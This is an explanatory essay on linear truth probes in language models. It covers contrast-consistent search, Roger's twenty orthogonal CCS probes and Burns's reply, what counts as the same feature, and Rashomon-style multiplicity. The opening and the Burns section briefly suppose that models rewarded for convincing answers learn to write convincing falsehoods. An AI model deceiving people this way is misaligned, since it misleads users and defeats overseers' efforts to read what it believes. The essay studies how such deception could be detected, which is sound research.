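# Do Many Orthogonal Truth Probes Mean Many Truth Features in a Language Model?

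## Truth probes and the finding of twenty orthogonal ones

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the text the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers are a poor guide to the information inside it. A model that learns by imitating human writing reproduces human errors, and a model that people reward for convincing answers may learn to write convincing falsehoods. If the model's internal activity still differs between true and false statements, a probe might detect that difference.

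Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (March 2023) examined one of the best-known kinds of truth probe and found at least twenty of them in the same model, all orthogonal to one another and nearly as accurate as the first. Roger concluded that the model has many truth-like features. Collin Burns, first author of the paper that introduced the method, replied that the twenty probes might amount to a single feature.

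### Activations, probes and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation, which has 1,024 or 4,096 numbers in the two models Roger studied. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Researchers usually take the activation from this sum at the last token. In GPT-type models, each position has access only to the text up to that point, so only the last position has access to the whole statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) and several earlier studies use the last token.

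A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products to get the probe score. It outputs "true" if the score is above a threshold and "false" if the score is below it.

Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, and that four statements produced these:

| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (0.8, 0.6) | Score with weights (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
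| Cats are mammals (true) | (3, 1) | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Seven is a prime number (true) | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Cats are reptiles (false) | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | 0.4 |
| Eight is a prime number (false) | (−1, −2) | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of zero classifies all four correctly. Its answer changes where 0.8 times the first coordinate plus 0.6 times the second equals zero, which is a straight line through the origin. With three coordinates the boundary would be a plane, and with 1,024 it is a flat surface of 1,023 dimensions, called the separating hyperplane. The probe's direction is its weight vector scaled to length one. This direction is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so rotating it rotates the hyperplane too.

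Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. For the two probes in the table, the dot product is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The second probe is useless because no threshold separates the true statements, which score −1.0 and 0.4, from the false ones, which score 0.4 and −1.0. In this example, all the information about truth lies along the first direction. Roger's result surprised many people because it is natural to expect a real model to be similar, with one good direction and little useful information orthogonal to it. But orthogonal weights do not by themselves make the scores of two probes statistically independent.

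The average of the two true activations is (2.5, 1.5), and the average of the false ones is (−1.5, −1.5). Subtracting the false average from the true average gives the mean difference, (4, 3), which in this example points exactly along the first probe. In real activations, a trained probe and the mean difference can point in quite different directions.

Researchers have often found that a linear probe can read the truth of a statement from a model's activations. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from this finding but adds that one direction does not carry everything. Probes could still be picking up the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training classifiers on wording alone, without any language model. On most of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used in 2023 to report truth directions, these classifiers score close to 0.5, which is chance.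 When the training statements say which of two numbers is larger or smaller and the test statements are Spanish-English translations, the wording classifiers score 0.49, while the published probes on two Llama-2 models both reach 0.97. Probes can also transfer very badly. In the smaller of those models, probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements, so they had almost every answer backwards.

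### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe ordinarily requires labels, so somebody has to know which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that could one day work on questions no human can answer, so in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* they trained probes without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

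The researchers start with a set of yes-no questions and turn each one into a contrast pair by appending the two possible answers. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form one pair. The researchers run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token of each.

Burns and colleagues next normalise the activations. The two activations in a pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. Only the truth difference is of interest, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations. This removes whatever the "Yes" texts have in common, and likewise for the "No" texts. It doesn't remove the truth difference, because the datasets are balanced so that about half of the "Yes" texts are true.

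A linear probe then computes a score for each normalised activation, and a squashing function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one of them is near zero.

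| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss needs both of its terms, because a probe could minimize the consistency term alone by returning 0.5 for every text, or the confidence term alone by calling every text false.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) shows that, for a linear probe without a constant term, the consistency condition means that the scores of a statement and its negation must sum to zero. A probe whose weights are all zero meets this condition trivially, as does one whose direction is orthogonal to all the data, but the confidence term rules both out. The search is therefore for a direction along which the two members of each pair land far from zero and on opposite sides of it.

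The first two rows of the table give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss does not determine the sign of a CCS probe. Reversing the signs of a probe's weights and constant changes every probability p to 1 − p. This leaves the consistency loss unchanged, and it also leaves the confidence loss unchanged as long as the two probabilities add up to one. CCS therefore sorts texts into two groups without determining which group is true.

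To evaluate the method, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This choice uses one bit of information from the true answers and guarantees a score of at least 50%. They also described a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group it falls into is the false one. Bashkansky (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used conjunctions in a similar way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

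To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", and checks whether the average exceeds 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten datasets, which ranged from the sentiment of film reviews to story completion and common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had seen most of the datasets in training. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one label, and 83.7% for logistic regression, which trains a linear probe with labels. CCS's accuracy varied widely between models. It was 82.1% on UnifiedQA, a model specialised in question answering, but only 61.7% on GPT-J, a plain text predictor. In one test the researchers put absurd wrong answers in front of each question. UnifiedQA's own accuracy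 fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

EleutherAI, a research group that tried to improve on CCS, describes its effectiveness as highly variable across runs, datasets and models. It is also unclear whether most of the method's accuracy comes from its loss. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary the most, and this simpler method averaged 70.1%, about one point less than CCS. Whatever separates true from false in these pairs seems prominent enough for quite different methods to find it.

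### The hypothesis of a few truth-like features

In a companion essay on the larger purpose of CCS, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) considers a future model, "GPT-n", that knows much more than people do but still learns by predicting human text. Such a model would benefit from tracking both whether a statement is true and whether a human would call it true. Both quantities satisfy the CCS objective, because a person who calls a statement true will usually call its negation false. CCS could therefore find either one, but a safety researcher wants the one that tracks whether the statement is true.

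Burns thought the difficulty manageable because of four hypotheses. The first is that the model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features, since it would have little reason to track, on every random question, whether Bill Gates in particular would agree. The second is that researchers can list all of these features with something like CCS, for instance by finding one, then looking for another that has a low loss and is decorrelated with the first, and so on. The third is that one feature on the list will represent what the model itself takes to be true. The fourth is that the list is short enough for researchers to identify that feature without labels.

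The argument depends on the number of candidates, because choosing one out of N takes log₂ N bits, or that many well-chosen yes-or-no facts. Burns imagined that one to three bits would still be missing, which means two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. The essay also sketches a test that might supply one bit. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, the feature for "what a human would say" should give probabilities near 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0 or 1. This test works against a rival feature that someone has thought of and whose behaviour they can predict. Applying it to candidates that nobody can describe seems much harder, and if there were hundreds of thousands of them, the plan would need a different way of choosing.

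Burns writes in the essay that the original results do not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone can tell a model's beliefs apart from what a human would say.

### Roger's experiment

Roger modified the original code, which contained serious bugs, and used it with two of the original models, GPT-J and the 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA. UnifiedQA has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the answer. Like Burns and colleagues, Roger took activations from the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder and the last layer of GPT-J.

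For each model, Roger kept only the datasets on which a linear probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so the results cover only cases in which true and false texts are already easy to separate. Roger ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

The first result favoured CCS. One probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. If CCS had found a different quirk in each dataset, the single probe should have done worse, so the activations have something in common across the tasks.

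Roger then measured untrained probes, which are random directions like those from which CCS normally starts its search. On some of the easier datasets, they averaged 75% accuracy. Part of this comes from the choice of labelling, since a probe that is right 30% of the time counts as right 70% of the time once its answers are reversed. But reversal alone could not raise the average to 75% if random directions carried no information about truth. Roger advised comparing CCS with random probes rather than with chance. Burns agreed, but disputed the description of CCS as only modestly better than random, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, and recalled a narrow earlier check in which they had scored close to chance.

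The central experiment was recursive CCS, an idea that Roger credits to Nora Belrose. It goes as follows:

1. Train a CCS probe in the usual way and record its direction.
2. Train a second CCS probe under the constraint that its direction be orthogonal to the first.
3. Train a third that is orthogonal to both, and continue in this way for twenty rounds.

Recursive CCS requires each new probe's weights to be orthogonal to those of the probes already found. This has the same effect as ablation, which deletes each activation's component along the earlier directions before running CCS on what is left. Burns had proposed a different condition, that a second feature be decorrelated with the first.

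With a probe trained on all the datasets, accuracy on UnifiedQA fell only from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. It should have collapsed if one direction had held all the information about truth. Average accuracy fell only slightly over all twenty rounds, and the effect was clearest on UnifiedQA. The twentieth probe on UnifiedQA still had 1,005 of the original 1,024 dimensions to search. Roger stopped there, so twenty is a lower bound on the number of such probes.

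Roger used these probes to estimate how much information it would take to find the model's beliefs. Choosing among twenty candidates takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is well within what Burns had allowed for. But Roger reported that adding candidates together often yields another good candidate, once one adjusts the size of the weights and the threshold. If each of the twenty directions can be either in or out of the sum, there are 2²⁰ combinations, and choosing among them takes 20 bits, which is why Roger stated that at least 20 bits are necessary. The evidence that combinations work is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the argument, because Roger had tested them with an older codebase and did not include those experiments in the post.

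Roger ran CCS ten times on each dataset and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. On the datasets where CCS was accurate, the similarities were around 0.4 or higher. Roger interpreted this as CCS finding roughly the same direction each time, even though many good directions were available. A cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66 degrees, which may seem too wide to count as the same direction, but two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, so the similarity is far greater than chance would produce.

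*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) later measured the similarity between directions from repeated CCS runs on a smaller UnifiedQA model. It averaged 0.84 over five datasets, against 0.02 for random directions, with a low of 0.51 on a news-topic dataset. Directions trained with labels had an average similarity of only 0.26 to the CCS directions, and were nearly orthogonal to them on two of the five datasets, the news topics and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Two methods aimed at the same labels can therefore find nearly orthogonal directions, even though repeated runs of one method tend to give similar ones.

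Roger reported two further weaknesses of CCS that bear on what "truth-like" means. The natural test of a truth-like direction is a low CCS loss on texts not seen in training. A probe that returned 0.4 for every text would have a loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.2, the best that a constant answer can do. One weakness is that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on new texts, even though they remained accurate. For example, suppose a probe gives a true "Yes" text p⁺ = 0.95 and its false partner p⁻ = 0.6. The probe calls both texts true, and the loss is 0.66. But the final answer is still correct, because the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.675, which is above 0.5. This did not trouble Burns, who regarded CCS as a way of sorting texts into two groups and considered accuracy more important than loss.

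The other weakness was that the accuracy of CCS at GPT-J's last layer sometimes fell sharply when Roger added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer. The probe held up better eight layers earlier, and the added phrase hardly affected UnifiedQA at either depth. Roger tentatively suggested that the last layer of a text predictor holds mainly what is useful for predicting the next word. UnifiedQA is therefore the cleaner of the two cases, and its training had also come closest to the task on which Roger tested it.

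When Roger removed the mean difference instead of a CCS direction, the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes dropped to about 50%. This result complicates the view that the twenty directions are interchangeable.

### From a second probe to a truth subspace

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) soon used the recursive method too, in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They studied LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and focused on its attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one token to another. They turned TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to test for popular misconceptions, into 5,918 labeled question-answer pairs. They then trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, while the best probe reached 83.3% accuracy.

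Li and colleagues then trained a second probe on the same head and labels, orthogonal to the first, citing Roger for the constraint. It also did better than chance, and they inferred that truth lies in a subspace and not only in a single direction. They used the second probe mainly to plot the data in two dimensions, and in that plot the true and false answers overlap heavily. Above-chance accuracy is a much weaker result than Roger's, where each new probe was almost as accurate as the one before.

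*Truth Forest* (2023) deliberately trains sets of mutually orthogonal probes. Stricter orthogonality constraints left fewer effective probes, but the effective ones performed comparably. True and false samples also formed more varied patterns along orthogonal directions than along similar ones, which the paper describes as useful diversity. Describing truth as a subspace has since become common. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, for instance, builds on work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that describes truth as two-dimensional, with one dimension depending on whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

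### Two readings of the same result

Burns welcomed the experiments and accepted most of the findings, adding that the original paper had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. The disagreement was over what follows from them. Roger's argument runs:

1. Each of the twenty directions that recursive CCS finds classifies true and false statements about as well as the first.
2. The directions are orthogonal, and orthogonal probes use completely different information.
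3. A direction that meets the CCS objective well and classifies truth accurately is a truth-like feature.
4. So the model has many truth-like features, at least twenty.
5. Combinations of these directions are often good candidates as well, so singling out the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs takes at least 20 bits.

Burns's reply can be put in the same form:

1. When two clusters of points lie well apart in a high-dimensional space, a large range of hyperplanes will separate them, so many accurate directions are to be expected even if the model represents only one thing.
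2. What matters about a probe, for someone who wants to learn what a model takes to be true, is how it divides statements into true and false. Directions that produce roughly the same division are functionally equivalent.
3. Removing a single direction, the mean difference, destroys all the accuracy that linear probes can reach.
4. So there is functionally just one truth-like feature.

Burns offered the first premise as a best guess about Roger's results and said that the removal experiment suggested the conclusion. Roger had taken the same experiment to show that the many good directions do not come from intrinsic redundancy in the data, and that CCS is inefficient at finding the information about truth in the activations. Burns proposed using CCS to sort the statements into two groups, then testing whether the difference between the groups' mean activations gives a better direction, and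 whether its predictions differ meaningfully from those of the CCS probe.

The accuracies in Roger's post are not enough to determine whether the twenty probes classify statements the same way. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% could agree on 99% of statements if they misclassify nearly the same ones, or on only 83% if they never misclassify the same statement.

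## What it means for two directions to be the same feature

The twenty probes count as one feature or twenty depending on what a feature is and how similar two directions must be to count as the same feature. Roger and Burns meant different things by "feature".

### Three senses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for several kinds of object. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons and circuit components as examples, and attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the level at which to study a network. Three senses of the word matter for truth probes.

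Roger used the simplest definition, in which a feature is a direction in activation space and a truth-like feature is a direction with a low CCS loss. He pointed out in a comment on Burns's essay that there can be an enormous number of these. Suppose a model stores each fact in its own coordinate. A statement of the fact puts 1 in that coordinate and 0 in all the others, and its negation puts −1 there instead. Any direction whose weights are all 1 or −1 then gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, and if the probe scales those scores up, its CCS loss is close to zero. With d facts there are 2ᵈ such directions, one for each way of labeling the facts true or false, so all but one mislabel at least one fact. In the post on the twenty probes, Roger also required accuracy, which excludes most of these directions.

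Another reader objected that a network cannot hold exponentially many features, because its number of parameters limits what it can compute. Roger answered that this limit applies to a different notion of feature. Both were right, because the limit applies to features the network itself uses, and a direction that only a researcher reads needs no extra parameters.

Burns's essay counts latent variables, quantities that vary from input to input and are reflected in the activations, such as what a human would say or what the model believes. Burns guessed that 2022 models represented something like the human's answer and nothing else of this kind, and that a far more capable model might also represent its own view and perhaps a prediction of what a misaligned AI would say. Many directions can reflect a single latent variable, and one direction can mix several. Researchers in causal representation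 learning, which tries to recover hidden variables from observations, allow for this by asking whether they can recover the variables up to an equivalence class, meaning a set of descriptions that count as the same answer.

A stricter sense requires the model to use the feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a view on which a direction gets its meaning from training, because training makes the model use it in ways that matter for prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise requires a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, and adds that several structures may pass this test. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures use by replacing one input's coordinate along a direction with another input's and recording how much the network's output changes on average. If the change is near zero, the direction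 is causally inert, and the paper calls any large weight that a probe gives it dead weight.

The three senses can give three different counts for the same model. Suppose a model writes one quantity, whether a statement is true, into twenty coordinates, and its later layers read only two of them. Roger's sense gives at least twenty features, Burns's gives one, and the sense that requires use gives two. If later layers read none of the coordinates, the last count would be zero.

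### Five grades of sameness

"The same feature" can also mean more than one thing. Two probes might have:

1. the same direction, so that their weight vectors have a cosine of 1;
2. the same scores on the data, apart from a change of scale and a constant shift;
3. the same labels on the data, so that they call the same statements true;
4. the same labels on new kinds of input;
5. the same effect on the model, so that adding either weight vector to the activations changes the output in the same way.

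Probes with the same direction match on the other four as well, provided that their thresholds and the size of the intervention match. Likewise, the same scores give the same labels if the thresholds correspond. Few other implications hold, as a small example shows. Four statements produce activations with four coordinates:

| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| True | (3, 2, 0, 3) |
| True | (2, 3, 0, 2) |
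| False | (−3, −2, 0, −3) |
| False | (−2, −3, 0, −2) |

The fourth coordinate copies the first on every input the model could receive. The third is zero for all four statements but varies in other kinds of text, and the model's later layers read only the first coordinate. Probe A, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0), reads that coordinate too. All the probes have a threshold of zero, and the new kind of input is a text with activation (2, −1, −4, 2). Compared with A, three other probes come out as follows:

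| Probe | Weights | Same direction as A? | Same scores? | Same labels? | Same label on the new input? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| C | (1, 0, 1, 0) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

B classifies the same statements as true as A does but ranks them differently. C matches A's scores exactly on the original statements and steers the model exactly as A does, but it classifies the new input the opposite way. D matches A on every possible input, but adding its weights to an activation has no effect because no later layer uses the copy.

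Which grade matters depends on the purpose. Burns's functional equivalence is roughly the third grade, sameness of labels. But CCS is ultimately meant for questions that no human can answer, and these may well be a new kind of input. In the discussion under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Burns played down the difference, because researchers can always add those questions to the unlabelled training data. Adding them would turn the fourth grade into the third, at least for questions that somebody has already written down.

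For almost any purpose, requiring the same feature to have the same direction is too strict. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in a puzzle-solving network, Sudoku probes for broken row, column and subgrid rules had cosines of about 0.95 with one another, but probes for the same rule had a cosine of only about 0.71 across random seeds. Judged by direction, a row probe would be closer to a column probe than to a row probe from another seed. On mazes, several probes reached accuracies between 77.8% and 84.9% even though their directions were not stable.

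Probes are not equivalent just because they all classify well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three standard kinds of probe that predict which of two conflicting instructions a language model will follow. It calls them equivalent as classifiers and describes their three distinct directions as perpendicular to the same hyperplane. But a hyperplane has only one perpendicular direction, so the probes must have three different hyperplanes, which could at most divide the data in the same way. Even that is doubtful, because the probes' accuracies, averaged over the two classes, were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92 at their best layers, which differed. Two probes whose accuracies are 16 points apart cannot give every example the same label.

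### The covariance-weighted cosine

The ordinary cosine compares two probes' weights without reference to any data. To compare their scores, one needs to know how the activations vary.

Let x be an activation, μ the average activation, and w_A and w_B the weights of two probes. The first probe's score is w_Aᵀx, which is just the weighted sum, and its distance from its own average is w_Aᵀ(x − μ). The covariance of the two scores is the average, over the data, of the product of these distances:

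average of w_Aᵀ(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀw_B = w_AᵀΣw_B

Here Σ, the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ, is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. By the same steps, the variances of the two scores are w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the correlation between the scores is

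w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is the covariance-weighted cosine. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) call it Mahalanobis cosine similarity in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* and use it to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of truth will work on another. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine. The two cosines are therefore equal for every pair of probes only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

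The scores of two orthogonal probes can be strongly correlated or almost uncorrelated. Probes A and B are orthogonal, so their ordinary cosine is 0. On the four statements, the first two coordinates each have a variance of 6.5 and their covariance is 6, so the probes' scores correlate at 6/6.5, or 0.92. The two orthogonal probes we used to introduce the idea of a direction, with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), have scores that correlate at only −0.04 on their four statements.

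Probes with similar scores can have even more different weights when there are directions in which the data do not vary. A direction v is flat in this sense if vᵀx is the same for every activation x in the data. Adding any multiple of v to a probe's weights shifts every score by the same constant, and shifting the threshold by that constant restores every label. For example, if a probe's weights w and a flat direction v are orthogonal and both have length one, the probes w + v and w − v have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0. They are therefore orthogonal, but they rank all statements identically. With nineteen linearly independent flat directions, one can build twenty mutually orthogonal probes in this way, with scores that differ only by constants.

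Real activations rarely have exactly zero variance in any direction, but in many directions they barely vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192, and explain that these low-variance directions cannot affect classification. The CCS loss depends only on a probe's output, so it doesn't penalise weight in such directions. Roger's code had a small separate penalty on large weights. Without this penalty, the loss on new texts became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat, possibly because some of the weight lay in directions where the activations barely varied in the training data but varied more in other texts.

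Researchers still infer independence from the weights alone. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes for six internal states in five models. The absolute cosines between the probes averaged less than 0.06 and never exceeded 0.25, which the paper takes as confirmation that the six are structurally independent. It also reports that a single direction accounts for 68% to 97% of the variance among the raw differences in mean activation, and interprets this direction as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt. The probes may well isolate something specific beyond that signal, but small cosines between their weights cannot show this. Correlations between their scores would be a better test.

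### Alex Mennen's example

Roger's summary described the twenty orthogonal probes as using completely different information. In a comment on Roger's post, Alex Mennen gave a case in which this is false. Every coordinate of the activation is the same quantity X plus a little noise of its own:

xᵢ = X + εᵢ

Each of n coordinates is the sum of a shared variable X and its own noise term. A probe that reads only the first coordinate and a probe that reads only the second have orthogonal weights, and there are n such probes in total. If X has a variance of 1, each noise term has a variance of 0.01, and all of them are independent, then each probe's score has a variance of 1.01. The covariance of the two scores is 1, because they share only X, so their correlation is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

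Suppose also that the model treats half the statements as true (X = 1) and half as false (X = −1), and that it is mistaken about 9% of them. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it would have to reach ten standard deviations to change the sign of a score. Both probes are therefore 91% accurate, and they get practically the same 9% of statements wrong because they read the same X from different directions.

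A correlation of 0.99 does not always mean such close agreement on labels. If X followed a bell curve centred on the threshold, many statements would lie so near the threshold that a little noise could change their labels. The two probes would then disagree on about 4.5% of statements, even though their scores correlated at 0.99.

The example shows that the premise does not hold in general. Roger agreed and offered a simpler case in which all positive points lie at (1, …, 1) and all negative points at (−1, …, −1), so every coordinate is a perfect classifier. Roger added that real datasets also have this redundancy, with highly correlated coordinates, and then defended a different claim, about what happens when one removes a direction.

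Another exchange in the same discussion suggests an easy test. One reader expected a combination of the twenty probes to do substantially better than the best of them, because orthogonal probes use roughly uncorrelated information. Roger doubted it but invited the reader to run the experiment. He argued that a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, so if some sum were much better, training with labels should already have found it. A further reply predicted some gain on new texts, from averaging out uncorrelated errors. The size of the gain would indicate how independent the probes' errors are. Three probes with 91% accuracy and independent errors would reach 97.7% by majority vote, whereas three that made identical errors would stay at 91%.

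### How far accurate probes can disagree

Mennen also argued that something like the example must be happening whenever several orthogonal probes all perform well. Part of this follows from arithmetic. When there are only two labels, two probes disagree on a statement exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both have accuracy p on the same statements, each is wrong on a fraction 1 − p, so they disagree on at most 2(1 − p) of the statements and agree on at least 2p − 1. Two probes with 91% accuracy therefore agree on at least 82% of the statements.

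The guarantee comes from the shared labels, and it would hold for two probes that had nothing else in common. The errors show whether they do:

| Errors of two probes, each 91% accurate | Agreement | Share of one probe's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 82% | 0% |
| Independent | 84% | 9% |
| Half coincide | 91% | 50% |
| Always coincide | 100% | 100% |

Probes with independent errors would also agree 84% of the time, so that agreement rate doesn't establish that they represent a single feature. The last column is much more informative. Mennen was therefore right that accurate probes must overlap a good deal, but accuracy cannot show that they share one score with little noise.

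It also cannot show that they track the same latent variable. Suppose one probe follows the truth, another follows what people believe, and people are right about 91% of the statements in a dataset. The two probes then agree on 91% of the statements, and only the other 9% distinguish them. When nobody knows the answers, p is unknown and the guarantee no longer holds.

The same arithmetic creates a difficulty for Burns's plan to search for decorrelated truth-like features. If true and false statements are equally common, and each probe calls half the statements true, then two probes with 91% accuracy give answers with a correlation of at least 0.64, so a second accurate probe cannot be uncorrelated with the first. Recursive CCS requires only orthogonality, so it can return the same variable twenty times. But a search that strictly required decorrelated answers could miss a different variable,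 such as human opinion, because it usually matches the truth. To find it, the search would need data on which human opinion and the truth often differ.

Statisticians have long studied models that perform equally well but differ from one another. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's loss. Predictive multiplicity is the extent to which models in the set give different predictions for the same case. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this literature, reserves the word "multiplicity" for differences in behaviour that matter in context. This is close to what Burns meant by asking whether directions were equivalent "for my purposes".

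Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, distinguish three properties of a set of good models that can be confused: how many models there are, how often their predictions differ, and whether they rely on different evidence when their predictions agree. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often gave fewer near-optimal networks but more disagreement between them. Varying the order of the data, or which units were randomly switched off during training, tended to give more near-optimal networks with fairly consistent predictions. The number of good solutions is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree, and this applies to Roger's count of twenty.

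Several of the field's measures would apply directly to truth probes. Ambiguity is the fraction of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree. It can be large even when every pair of probes agrees most of the time. For example, if twenty probes each had 91% accuracy and independent errors, at least two would disagree on about 85% of statements. Discrepancy is the largest number of predictions that could change if one model replaced another. Apicella and colleagues also calculate the fraction of pairs of models that disagree on each case, which a researcher could use to find contested statements and read them.

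These measures compare only the final labels. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) introduces a measure for models that output probabilities, as CCS probes do. Two CCS probes might give a statement probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, and both label it true. Burns's 50/50 test for telling a model's own belief from a human's opinion depends on this difference in probability, so probes with identical labels could give different results on it.

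### Counting labellings instead of directions

Roger's figure of at least 20 bits depends on which weights are allowed when combining the probes. For the same model and probes, the figure rises to 66 bits with ten possible weights per probe instead of two, and it has no finite value with arbitrary weights.

Finding out which statements a model takes to be true requires choosing a labelling of the data, and many directions may produce the same one. If the candidate directions produce K different labellings, log₂ K bits are enough to choose between them. In Mennen's example, with X well away from zero, every combination that either includes or excludes each coordinate gives practically the same labels, so K is 1 and the choice takes no bits, apart from one bit to decide which group is the true one. With a probe for the truth and a probe for human opinion, K is 2 and the choice takes one bit.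 Where every fact has its own coordinate, the candidates produce 2ᵈ labellings and the choice takes d bits. For Roger's combinations, K could be anywhere from a handful to about a million.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how bad a wrong choice would be. If the candidates agree on 970 of 1,000 statements and label the remaining 30 in eight different ways, choosing correctly takes three bits, but a random choice would differ from the right candidate on at most 3% of the labels. That error may be tolerable, but not if the 30 statements are the ones on which the model is more accurate than people, because labeling those is the reason for building the probe.

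The number of bits needed to choose among probes depends on which statements are included. Probes A, B, C and D give the same labels to the four original statements, so choosing among them takes no bits. A and D label the new input "true" while B and C label it "false", so including that input means it takes one bit to choose between the two pairs.

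## Why two separated clusters admit many accurate probes

With a simple model, we can turn Burns's guess about well-separated clusters into a calculation of how far apart the clusters must be for twenty orthogonal probes to be accurate. The model also suggests testing whether the probes make the same mistakes.

### The accuracy of a tilted probe

Suppose the activations of true statements form one cluster and those of false statements form another of equal size. Each cluster is a spherical Gaussian, meaning its activations follow a bell curve around the centre with the same standard deviation, s, in every direction. The vector between the two centres is the mean difference, and its length is D.

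Now take a probe whose direction has a cosine of c with the mean difference. Only the part of the gap that lies along the probe's direction affects its scores, so the two clusters' average scores differ by cD. Within each cluster the scores have a standard deviation of s, whichever way the probe points. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, at a distance of cD/2 from each. The probe misclassifies a statement only if noise moves its score by more than cD/2 towards the other cluster, so

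accuracy = Φ(cD/2s)

Here Φ(z), the normal distribution function, is the probability that a quantity with a bell-curve distribution falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean. It is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.84 at z = 1 and 0.98 at z = 2.

| Cosine with the mean difference | Angle | Accuracy if D = 4s | Accuracy if D = 12s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 97.7% | one error in a billion |
| 0.5 | 60° | 84.1% | 99.9% |
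| 0.224 | 77° | 67.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 57.9% | 72.6% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 50% |

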